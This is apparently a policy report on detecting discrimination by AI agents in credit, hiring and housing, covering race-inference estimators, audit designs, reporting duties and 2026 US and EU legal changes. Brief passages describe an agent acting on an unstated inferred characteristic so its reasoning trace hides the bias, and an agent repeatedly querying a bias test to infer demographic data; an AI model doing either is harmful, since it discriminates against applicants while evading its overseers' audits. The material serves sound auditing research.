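Analysts commonly use one of two methods to estimate a gap between groups from these probabilities. Thresholding assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it is above a cutoff, such as 50 percent, and drops anyone who has no probability above the cutoff. Weighting splits each person between groups, so the applicant above would count as 0.75 of a Black applicant and 0.21 of a White one.

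Chen and colleagues show with a small example how thresholding can go wrong. A rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The analyst knows only where each person lives. The first two lending policies below are theirs, and the third reverses the second:

| Share of applicants approved | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
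| Rich: everyone. Poor: nobody | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich: A 70%, B 80%. Poor: A 20%, B 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Rich: A 80%, B 70%. Poor: A 30%, B 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Thresholding treats everyone in the rich neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the poor one as group B, so it counts the whole difference between neighbourhoods as a difference between groups. Weighting is accurate under the first policy, because the lender treats neighbours alike. Under the third, where a regulator most needs an accurate figure, the lender favours group A within each neighbourhood. Weighting then understates the gap, because it assigns both groups their neighbourhood's average approval rate.

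Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million HMDA records from 2011 and 2012. They predicted race from the census tract and checked the results against the race applicants had reported. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the cutoff from 50 to 90 percent made thresholding worse. The share of applicants it dropped rose from 6.5 to 63 percent, and those who remained lived in the most segregated places.

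### What newer estimators add

Thresholding can also understate a gap. In a hypothetical neighbourhood, 100 applicants have surnames that make them 20 percent likely to be Black, and another 100 have surnames that make them 80 percent likely. All applicants who aren't Black are White. The lender approves 86 percent of White applicants and 76 percent of Black applicants, regardless of surname, so it approves 84 percent of the first set and 78 percent of the second. The true gap between White and Black applicants is 10 points, but thresholding estimates it at 6 and weighting at 3.6.

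*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) shows that with thresholding in a single area, the estimated gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. Here, 20 percent of the people the analyst labels Black are White, and 20 percent of those labeled White are Black, so the estimate is 10 × (1 − (0.2 + 0.2)) = 6.

The newer estimators recover the 10 points from how approval changes with the probability of being Black. Approval falls by 6 points as that probability rises from 20 to 80 percent. Extending the trend in a straight line gives 86 percent approval at a probability of zero and 76 percent at a probability of one. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, prove that an ordinary regression on the probabilities recovers the gap correctly if the probabilities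 are accurate and if name and address affect approval only through race. McCartan and colleagues' method, called BIRDiE, lets approval also depend on where people live, so only surnames must have no effect of their own on approval.

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter file, which records voters' race. In the file, Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered as Democrats. Weighting estimated the gap at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE at 48.5. Fisher and colleagues, who work for a company that sells lending software, tested their method on partly simulated mortgage data for Los Angeles. It cut the typical error in the Black-White approval ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. They changed both the estimator and the starting probabilities, which they adjusted for income, so the comparison doesn't show how much the regression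 contributed.

Chasalow and colleagues extend this work to places without official tables of names by race. They start with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write, and correct them using data on where each group lives. The correction is needed because a name can be typical of a group even when most people with that name belong to other groups. "Lee" is on their list of Asian surnames, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. They also tested the method on religious sects in Lebanon, so a regulator could use it for an agent that operates in many countries.

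### When the data give only a range

All the newer estimators would fail if the decision-maker reacted to names. McCartan and colleagues acknowledge this exception, which is serious for agents because they read the name on every document. Suppose an agent approved 84 percent of people with the first set of surnames and 78 percent of people with the second, regardless of their race. The analyst would see the same data as before, but the true gap would now be 3.6 points, as weighting estimates, and the newer estimators would overstate it as 10 points.

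Without either assumption, the analyst can calculate only the range of gaps that fit the data. The 200 applicants include 100 of each race, and the lender denied 38 of them. All 38 could have been Black. At most 36 could have been White, with the other two Black, because the second set has 22 denials but only 20 White applicants. The gap could be anything from 38 percentage points against Black applicants to 34 in their favour.

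Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to predict race. The ranges contained the true gaps, but all were wide enough to include zero. Better predictors of race narrow the ranges. In a second dataset, on doses of the drug warfarin, genetic information predicted race well enough to show that an algorithm served Asian patients worse than others.

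A regulator that gets a wide range should therefore collect better data before it accuses anyone. It could ask a random sample of applicants for their race, then check whether people with similar names and addresses but different races had different results. This comparison would show which assumption is closer to the truth, as long as most of the sample answered.

### When the customer's agent hides the customer

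A user's agent is an AI agent that acts for the applicant or customer. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that such agents could make online shopping as anonymous as paying in cash. The agent would use its own account, pay with a single-use card and have the goods sent to a parcel locker. A seller that cannot tell who is buying cannot infer the buyer's race, so it cannot set prices or choose offers by race.

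The same anonymity would remove the evidence of discrimination. A customer who suspected unfair treatment could not find a comparable customer from another group, because other customers would also appear only as agents. Nobody could calculate results by group either. US courts dismiss complaints that lack specific facts, so a lawsuit would probably end before the customer could demand the seller's records. Mukherjee and Chang also expect wealthy and technically skilled people to get these agents first, leaving sellers free to discriminate against everyone else.

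The argument applies better to shops than to credit, jobs or housing. A mortgage lender has to verify a borrower's identity and income, an employer has to know whom it is hiring, and a landlord usually checks a tenant's history. An agent could still hide its user's identity while asking for quotes or asking whether it was worth applying. But a deployer can also discourage people at this early stage without formally refusing them, and anonymity would remove demographic data from a stage where regulators already have little.

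Anonymity can also be incomplete. Mukherjee and Chang concede in a footnote that device characteristics, payment data, a delivery address or links between sessions could reveal who the customer is. If the parcel locker is in a neighbourhood where 80 percent of residents are Black, the seller can make a good guess at the customer's race. The regulator would have to make the same guess from whatever the seller reported. If the report left out the device and the locker, the seller could discriminate without the regulator being able to detect it.

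Even perfect anonymity would prevent only disparate treatment, not disparate impact. Suppose a seller refuses all prepaid cards, and agents use them for 20 percent of customers in one group and 5 percent in another. The first group will be refused four times as often, even though the seller knows nothing about any customer. That disparate impact may or may not be justified, but nobody would have the data to raise the question.

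Mukherjee and Chang suggest that companies providing agents keep records that only a court could open. That would help someone already in court, but a regulator looking for patterns needs information about everyone. It would be better for the provider to ask each user for demographic details once, then send them to an independent body with the case number. The regulator could then compare groups without the deployer seeing those details.

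### When the deployer's agent guesses

A deployer's agent may also infer a characteristic that nobody asked it to consider. Darapaneni and colleagues show how to audit for this with an invented loan-servicing agent that proposes actions such as freezing an account. They generated a log of 6,000 accounts in which the agent inferred each holder's sex from the name, with 85 percent accuracy. They made the agent slightly harsher towards holders it classified as women, then checked whether an audit of the log would find the bias.

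The audit took the agent's guess at each account holder's gender from its reasoning trace, the text a model produces as it works through a task. The agent proposed action against 36.9 percent of the accounts it thought belonged to women and 31.2 percent of the others. That gap might have reflected differences in risk, so the researchers sorted the accounts into ten bands by risk score and found an average gap of 6.0 percentage points within bands. A regression estimated the effect at 0.36, close to the 0.35 they had planted. An effect of that size multiplies the odds of action by about 1.4.

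An audit based on people's actual sex would have found a smaller gap. If the agent was equally accurate for both sexes, it labelled 85 percent of women and 15 percent of men as women. If women and men also posed equal risk, the actual gap between them would be 0.70 × 6.0, or 4.2 points. Deployers should therefore record what the agent inferred separately from what the person reported.

The agent got the gender of 902 people wrong, and 314 of them faced action. The audit's code counts all 314 as harmed by the wrong guess. That overstates the harm, because about a third of all accounts faced action and women whom the agent took for men were treated more leniently. If half of the 902 were men taken for women, and the error raised their chance of action by 6 percentage points, it would have caused about 27 additional actions. Those men may still have a legal claim in some countries. Darapaneni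 and colleagues note that the UK's Equality Act covers discrimination based on a characteristic that someone is wrongly thought to have.

The exercise shows that the audit can find a bias the agent writes down, but it doesn't show that real agents have one. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act on a characteristic without naming it. The trace would then contain no sign of it, and the analyst would again need people's own answers.

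### Keep the answers away from the decision-maker

A deployer or regulator can collect those answers without showing them to whoever makes the decision:

| Design | Who can read the answers | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal firewall | The deployer's compliance staff | Any analysis, including file review | The deployer controls access |
| Trusted third party | An independent body | Group comparisons and choosing files to review | A single leak could expose everyone |
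| Encrypted computation | Nobody | Calculations agreed in advance | Examiners cannot pick out individual files |

Many lenders already use firewalls between their modellers and demographic data. Black and colleagues found that the staff who build models often cannot see this data or the results of bias tests. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers an automatic bias test but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the demographic data. An agent with access to such a test would need the same limit, since it could quickly test thousands of variations.

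Encrypted computation removes the need to trust one organisation with the answers. In 2018 Chen and colleagues cited the lack of secure methods for this as a reason why analysts had to infer race. A simple version, called secret sharing, splits each answer into two numbers and sends them to servers run by different organisations. The numbers are random, except that they add up to 1,001 for a minority applicant and 1,000 for anyone else. Here are three denied applicants:

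| Applicant | Minority? | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 417 | 584 |
| Second | No | 82 | 918 |
| Third | Yes | 950 | 51 |
| Total | 2 | 1,449 | 1,553 |

Neither server's numbers reveal on their own who is in the minority group. The two totals add up to 3,002, and the last three digits, 002, show that the lender denied two minority applicants. Counting approved minority applicants the same way gives the other number needed to calculate the group's denial rate. The servers must not report totals for very small groups, or for two groups that differ by one person, because subtracting one total from the other would reveal that person's answer.

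A regulator that expects to read files should prefer a trusted third party, because totals cannot show examiners which files to compare.

The law may have to change before a deployer can use any of these designs. Fisher and colleagues explain that the US regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts lenders from asking about race, with a few exceptions such as mortgages. Chen and colleagues note that lenders may invite applicants to identify themselves voluntarily for compliance testing. A reporting duty for agents that handle other kinds of credit would need its own exception, like the one Congress created for small-business loans.

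In Europe the obstacle is data protection law. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, names it and anti-discrimination law as the main legal tools against discriminatory AI, but here data protection law can make discrimination harder to detect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The ban does not cover sex or age. Inferring ethnicity from names does not avoid it, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban also covers data that indirectly reveal a protected characteristic. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use protected data to detect and correct bias if no other data would suffice. That exception did not originally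 cover deployers, who hold the records of what happened to each person, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed including them.

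## Assign the duty to report and the power to examine

A mortgage lender makes the lending decision and holds the record of it, so it was the obvious company for Congress to make responsible for HMDA reports. An AI agent may involve three companies: a developer that builds the model, a vendor that adds instructions and tools and sells the result as a product, and a deployer that uses the product. A regulator has to decide what to require of each.

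### Make the deployer report and the vendor confirm

| | Knows first-hand | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | When the model changed and how it behaves in tests | Whom the decisions affected |
| Vendor | Which deployers use which version, and with what instructions | What the deployer's staff did with the agent's output |
| Deployer | The final decision, the applicant's details and later results | Changes inside the model, and other deployers' results |

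The deployer should file the decision records, because only the deployer reliably knows how each case ended. Suppose an employer uses a vendor's agent to screen two groups of 100 job applicants, and the agent recommends interviewing 50 from each. The employer's recruiters then drop 20 of the recommended applicants from the first group and 5 from the second. The vendor's records show equal treatment, but the employer interviewed 30 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second.

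A deployer could pay its vendor to prepare the file, but the deployer should remain responsible for the contents. Otherwise each company could blame the other for missing cases.

The vendor should have its own, shorter duty to report, because a small employer can't report a change that nobody told it about. The vendor should register each version of its agent, list the deployers that use it, date every change to the instructions and count the cases the agent handled for each deployer. The regulator can use those counts to identify deployers that left cases out of their reports. The developer should tell vendors and the regulator when it changes or withdraws a model. A bank that builds its own agent on another company's model would have both the vendor's and the deployer's duties.

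Examiners' powers should follow the same division. Examiners need files and staff interviews from the deployer, instructions and logs from the vendor, and access to the developer's model to run test cases. The developer should therefore keep a withdrawn model for as long as deployers must keep their records.

### Choose which deployers must report

A law could set its threshold by the number of decisions, by sector or by how much a decision matters to the person affected. Here is how each would treat four invented deployers:

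| Deployer | Decisions a year | At least 1,000 decisions | Listed sector: credit, jobs or housing | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop whose agent handles refunds | 2,000,000 | Reports | Exempt | Exempt |
| Employer screening job applicants | 300 | Exempt | Reports | Reports |
| Landlord screening tenants | 400 | Exempt | Reports | Reports |
| Charity awarding emergency grants | 5,000 | Reports | Exempt | Reports |

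Volume is an easy test to verify, and the CFPB uses it in the small-business lending rule that lenders must follow from January 2028. But in these examples, it would cover the refunds and miss the jobs and homes. A list of sectors is predictable, but it would miss the charity until someone added grants. A stakes test would cover the charity, but each deployer would have to judge its own stakes, and some would understate them to avoid reporting. A reasonable compromise is to list sectors in the law, let the regulator add others where the stakes are high, and use volume to set how often and in how much detail a deployer reports.

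Small deployers that share an agent should file at least a short record, most of which the vendor could generate for them, so that a regulator can pool their decisions. A regulator needs about 1,500 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a six-point gap like Lender C's, using the same test and the same share of minority applicants. An employer with 300 applicants will seldom produce a clear result by itself, which is a statistical reason to exempt it, but five such employers using the same agent would together supply roughly enough decisions.

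### What examinations add to reports

Interviews by Black and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on what makes companies look for discrimination. The researchers contacted more than 100 people directly, through their own networks and by referral, and interviewed 35 from dozens of organisations. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 worked for outside firms, 7 were lawyers and 7 were regulators. After a pilot with six people, the researchers wrote separate questions for different roles. Interviews lasted up to an hour, and the team coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

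Everyone interviewed at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending unit. They said regulators' expectations and examinations drove the unit's work more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer's company searched for fairer models and documented the search, mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. A participant who knew the insurance industry saw no regular bias testing there and doubted that insurers would start until someone required it.

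But the two pressures overlap. One lawyer described a fair lending team that used news of settlements to argue for more work inside the company. Examiners also have influence partly because they can refer cases for enforcement.

Examinations could also limit what companies test for. An engineer said that companies tested mostly for discrimination by race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law covers other characteristics.

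Companies differed most in how they searched for a less discriminatory model, meaning one that predicts about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Most participants described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance. Other companies accepted no loss of performance. One lawyer's bank often skipped statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify those models.

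These choices affect applicants. Suppose a lender's best model scores 0.50 on a measure of how well it separates defaulters from other borrowers, with an eight-point gap in approvals. An alternative scores 0.49, with a five-point gap. The lender can switch only if it tolerates a 2 percent loss on that measure, and otherwise it will keep the wider gap. Outcome data would show the eight-point gap but not the rejected alternative, so examiners should be able to ask which alternatives the lender tried and why it rejected them. Several participants said executives could overrule the fair lending team, and some of the team's work was writing justifications for the regulator.

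The sample was not representative and included nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators. Interviewees may also have described their employers' conduct too favourably, and they spoke before the largest recent changes in federal policy. The interviews are good evidence that examinations led to testing, but the researchers did not measure whether the testing reduced discrimination.

Examinations also depend on who runs the agency. Black and colleagues point out that the CFPB effectively ended its review of potential disparate impact by memo, before it had changed any regulation. A new law could protect against this by setting a minimum number of examinations and giving a second body, such as a state attorney general, access to the records.

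Some of those examinations should cover deployers that the screen has cleared. Suppose a regulator picks 60 at random from 4,000 such deployers and finds unjustified differences in treatment at 3 of them. That suggests the screen missed about 200 deployers, but the sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 560.

### The federal credit rule now requires intent

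Examiners can act only on conduct that the law forbids, and in 2026 the CFPB narrowed what is forbidden in credit. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB proposed removing the test, received about 64,500 comments, and adopted the proposal unchanged (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The change took effect on 21 July.

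The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB reads those words as referring to the reason for a decision and finds nothing in the Act about effects. It also objects that the old rule relied on congressional committee reports instead of the Act's text. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes another argument that fear of liability may push lenders to balance their decisions by race, which could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

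The Justice Department reached the same conclusion in June, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). Its lawyers compared the Act with federal laws on employment, age discrimination and housing, which the Supreme Court has read as covering disparate impact. Each of those laws has a phrase about results, which the Act lacks. The employment law, for example, covers actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker.

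The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs suing over the rule, gives the critics' reply in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). It argues that Congress had *Griggs*, the 1971 case about the diploma requirement, in mind when it wrote the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A 1976 Senate report does name that case as a guide to applying the Act. NCLC adds that regulators and courts accepted disparate impact for about 50 years, and that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting.

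The history better supports the critics, but the missing phrase is a serious problem for them under the Supreme Court's recent approach. The Court has never decided the question for credit. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that some lower courts accepted disparate impact without examining it, or relied on the same committee reports. In 2018 that office had itself advised the CFPB that the broader reading was reasonable, at a time when courts deferred to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. The Court ended that practice in 2024, so judges don't have to defer to the CFPB's new reading either.

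Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), in Washington in May. Its co-plaintiffs include a coalition called Rise Economy and two firms that test for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI. They object to the CFPB's reading of the law and to its procedure, including a comment period of only 32 days. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. It expects an appeal whoever wins, and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston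 in October.

### Housing and state laws still cover disparate impact

The Fair Housing Act applies to mortgages and other loans secured on a home, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The housing department's proposal to repeal its disparate impact regulation would not change this. But Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that repeal could make the law harder to enforce, because courts alone would have to interpret it. KPMG (2026) notes that HMDA is also unchanged.

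Disparate-impact claims over credit cards, car loans and personal loans now depend mainly on state law, unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that disparate impact may be illegal under state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May.

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact regulation in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the lenders object that a challenger could rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and would not have to show that a gap was large or statistically significant. No court had ruled on these claims when the article appeared.

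If the lenders have described the regulation correctly, the choice of comparison could decide a case. Suppose 30 percent of a county's residents are Black, but 15 percent of a lender's applicants are. The lender approves 80 percent of each group, so 15 percent of its borrowers are Black. Its records show no gap in approvals, but the census comparison shows half as many Black borrowers as expected. The difference might come from the lender's marketing, or from residents' ages, incomes and interest in buying a home. Outcome records can show whether a gap arose at approval or earlier, but not why people didn't apply.

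### What outcome data can do when only intent counts

Where only disparate treatment is illegal, a residual gap is still useful evidence, but a gap caused by an evenly applied rule no longer supports a case by itself. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a disparate impact can sometimes suggest intent. It also says that a lender discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral criterion because it expects the criterion to correlate with race. Orrick (2026) reports that the CFPB's rule makes the same exception for criteria used as proxies with discriminatory intent.

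Outcome data can help find such proxies. Suppose a credit card company starts rejecting anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. The rule excludes 12 percent of Black applicants and 6 percent of White applicants. Among customers it accepted before the rule, those with less than two years at their address defaulted at the same 4 percent rate as everyone else.

Those figures would make up most of a disparate-impact case. Under an intent standard, examiners would use them to identify which rule to ask about, then look for the company's reason for it in emails, model documentation and tests of alternatives. If the company had honestly but wrongly believed that short stays predicted default, it would not have broken the federal rule. NCLC notes that the CFPB did not change Regulation B's record-keeping requirements, so examiners should still be able to find some of this evidence.

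Intent is harder to apply to an agent. The Office of Legal Counsel writes that a protected characteristic must be a "conscious factor in the creditor's decision". Suppose an agent asks for extra documents more often when an applicant's name suggests she is Black, although nobody told it to. The deployer might argue that no person intended this, and the regulator might answer that the deployer used race through its agent. A reporting law should settle this in advance by treating the agent's use of a protected characteristic as the deployer's own act.

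Regular reporting would also put deployers on notice of their agents' effects. A deployer that ignored two years of warnings would find it harder to give an innocent explanation, although knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

The CFPB's rule leaves another gap at the first contact. Its ban on discouraging applicants now covers only words and images, and no longer covers "acts or practices" such as where a lender opens branches. Words or images violate the ban only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that they would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. The ban can cover an agent's chat messages, but it probably doesn't cover slow replies or demands for more paperwork. NCLC says that people could still challenge extra paperwork under the Fair Housing Act for home loans, or under older civil rights laws that require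 proof of intent. Either way, they would need a record of what the agent asked of other applicants.

Black and colleagues' interviews suggest that companies may stop looking for such patterns. One lawyer said that testing without a legal mandate could create legal risk, because a company that finds a gap has evidence against itself. If the regulator receives the records and calculates the gap, a company can't avoid that evidence by not testing.

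### Do AI laws give regulators individual outcomes?

Several governments have written rules specifically for AI systems that make decisions about people. None of the three below gives a regulator a routine record of each decision, as HMDA does.

| Law | Main duties | Does a regulator routinely receive individual outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly independent audit of hiring tools, with a public summary | No |
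| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Impact assessments, and a notice to the attorney general if a deployer discovers discrimination | No |
| EU AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Automatic logs, monitoring and reports of serious incidents | No, but authorities can request logs |

New York City's law, enforced since July 2023, comes closest to measuring outcomes. An auditor calculates how often a tool selects or favourably scores people of each race and sex, and the employer publishes the totals. Nobody can adjust those totals for qualifications. The city's rules also sometimes let an employer rely on an audit that combines several employers' data, which can hide a gap. If one employer's tool selects 20 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of White applicants, another's does the reverse, and the groups are equal in size, the combined rate is 30 percent for both races.

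Few employers seem to publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores its duty. The city's enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. A reporting duty that begins with a register of vendors and their customers would reduce the uncertainty about which employers are covered.

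Colorado's 2024 law requires developers to give deployers information about a system's risks, and deployers to assess its effects every year. The attorney general can ask for these documents. But deployers have to report discrimination only after discovering it, which gives them a reason not to look for it. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 while it debated changes, so anyone who must comply should check the current text.

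The EU's law covers hiring and credit scoring, among other "high-risk" uses. Providers, which include most developers and vendors, must design systems that log events automatically and must monitor them after sale. Deployers must watch for problems and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, normally within 15 days.

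Incident reports work for failures that someone notices. But if 18 percent of applicants in one group are refused and 12 percent in another, no single refusal looks like an incident. By the time a regulator finds the gap in yearly data, the logs that might explain it could be gone. The law was due to apply to these uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027.

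### Can disclosure change conduct without examinations?

There is some evidence that requiring firms to report can change their behavior. From 2006, Denmark required firms with at least 35 employees to report men's and women's pay separately to their staff. In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (2022), Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues compared firms just above that size with slightly smaller ones. The law narrowed the pay gap by about two percentage points, mainly because men's pay rose more slowly. But employees see their employer every day and can bargain or leave. A rejected applicant lacks that influence over a company that uses an agent, and may never read its figures.

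Disclosure can also lead organisations to improve their figures in ways that harm the people they serve. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that providers responded by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. A deployer that has to publish its refusal rate could similarly let its agent discourage weaker candidates from applying. The refusal rate would fall, and only records that start at first contact would show why.

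## Test for the failures that outcome data from agents cannot show

A regulator could receive every decision record on time, from the right company, and still miss much of what goes wrong with an agent. HMDA data are informative partly because mortgage applicants all ask for much the same thing and lenders change their methods slowly. Agents, by contrast, change often, do work that is hard to compare, and increasingly deal with other agents. Some of the resulting failures show up in the records, but to find the others the regulator needs tests with invented applicants, reports from the people affected, or the agent's logs.

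### A fault that lasts one quarter

Suppose an agent decides 300 applications a quarter from each of two groups. It refuses 12 percent of both until October, when a new version starts refusing 20 percent of minority applicants:

| | Minority applicants refused | White applicants refused | Gap | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to September | 108 of 900 (12%) | 108 of 900 (12%) | 0 points | 0 |
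| October to December | 60 of 300 (20%) | 36 of 300 (12%) | 8 points | 2.7 |
| Whole year | 168 of 1,200 (14%) | 144 of 1,200 (12%) | 2 points | 1.5 |

The eight-point gap shrinks to two points in the yearly figure, a difference that could be due to chance. Splitting the records at the date of the change reveals the fault. An analyst who doesn't know the date can test every quarter, and the eight-point gap would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four tests.

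Two versions can also have opposite faults that cancel out in the combined data. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented job applicants who differed only in whether their names suggested a White or a Black person. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose the White-named applicants for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-named applicants by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no reliable difference. An employer that used GPT-3.5-turbo for 12 weeks and GPT-4o-mini for 40 would have almost no gap for the year, although it had treated applicants unequally throughout.

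Reporting by version solves this only for changes that somebody declares. An agent may also behave differently because a website it searches has changed or it has stored notes on earlier cases. A deployer can check for this by running the same invented applications every week, several times each, because a model can respond differently to identical requests. Morla and colleagues sent a model three identical requests at the setting meant to remove randomness and got two different actions.

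### Work that leaves nothing to compare

Many agents do work that does not end in an approval or a refusal. Suppose a landlord's agent handles 2,000 requests from tenants. Sorting them by problem, building and urgency gives 400 kinds of request, with five in each. If a tenth of the tenants belong to a minority group, about 59 percent of the kinds will include no minority tenant, so a matched comparison has to leave them out. An analyst should always report how many cases were left out, because a high number means the result describes only a small part of the agent's work.

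The landlord could record measures that apply to every request, such as how many days the tenant waited for an answer and whether the tenant had to ask again. These records would reveal slow service but might miss answers that were prompt but useless.

Invented cases avoid the matching problem because the tester writes both halves of each comparison. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how models summarised résumés after the signals of race or gender were changed. Changing race altered the summaries in meaningful ways more often than changing gender did. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) suggests extending its tests of yes-or-no decisions in a similar way, by measuring an answer's quality or counting how often it mentions a given subject. If a second model grades the answers, its biases will affect the result,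 so people should grade a sample without knowing which group each answer was for.

### One model behind many deployers

The earlier example pooled 40 small lenders on the assumption that their shared agent had the same effect at each one. That assumption may be wrong because deployers give the agent different instructions.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that simple anti-bias prompts had seemed to work in controlled tests of hiring. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups.

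Suppose 10 of 40 equally large employers give such an order and have 12-point gaps, while the other 30 have no gap. The pooled gap is 3 points, although no employer has a 3-point gap. Analysts should therefore group deployers by their instructions as well as by model version. Differences between deployers also make the average less certain. If the true gaps in the 40-lender example had a standard deviation of five points, the pooled z-score would fall from 3.4 to about 2.5.

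An analyst can separate the model's effect from that of the deployers who choose it by comparing changes over time. Suppose the average gap rises from 2 to 5 points at 20 deployers that switch to a new version in July, and from 2 to 3 points at 20 others that keep the old version. The new version then accounts for 2 of the first group's 3 extra points, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption would be false if the first group had also rewritten their instructions when they switched.

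A shared model can also shut the same people out everywhere. Suppose five employers each reject half of their qualified applicants. If they decide independently, about 3 percent of the qualified people who apply to all five will be rejected by all five. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer about a person, 50 percent will be. Each employer's records look the same in both cases. A regulator could see the difference only by linking each person's applications across employers. The independent body that holds demographic answers could do this, but it would then have a list of everywhere each person had applied.

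### When the applicant's agent is the weaker one

A bad result may come from the user's agent instead of the deployer's. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real possessions for 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. In two of four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. The participants were colleagues trading for small stakes, so the effect could be quite different elsewhere. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, which suggests that people with weak agents may not know they have reason to complain.

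Something similar happens in hiring. For *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), Pagan, Ebling and colleagues had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score them. Letters from the two small models that applicants can run free on a laptop did worst. In the most damaging combination, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates fell behind weaker ones only because of which model wrote their letters. Applicants who write for themselves may lose more. In simulations reported in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written résumés.

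These effects can create a gap in selection rates between racial groups. Suppose a screening agent selects 50 percent of applicants whose letters come from a paid model and 40 percent of those who used a free one, whatever their race. If 70 percent of White applicants and 40 percent of minority applicants use the paid model, the selection rates will be 47 and 44 percent. Adjusting for the writing model removes the three-point gap. That is appropriate in a test for disparate treatment, but a test for disparate impact should keep the gap, because the employer may be unable to justify a screener that favours people with a subscription. Pagan and colleagues did not measure which groups use which tools, so the size of any such gap in practice is not yet known.

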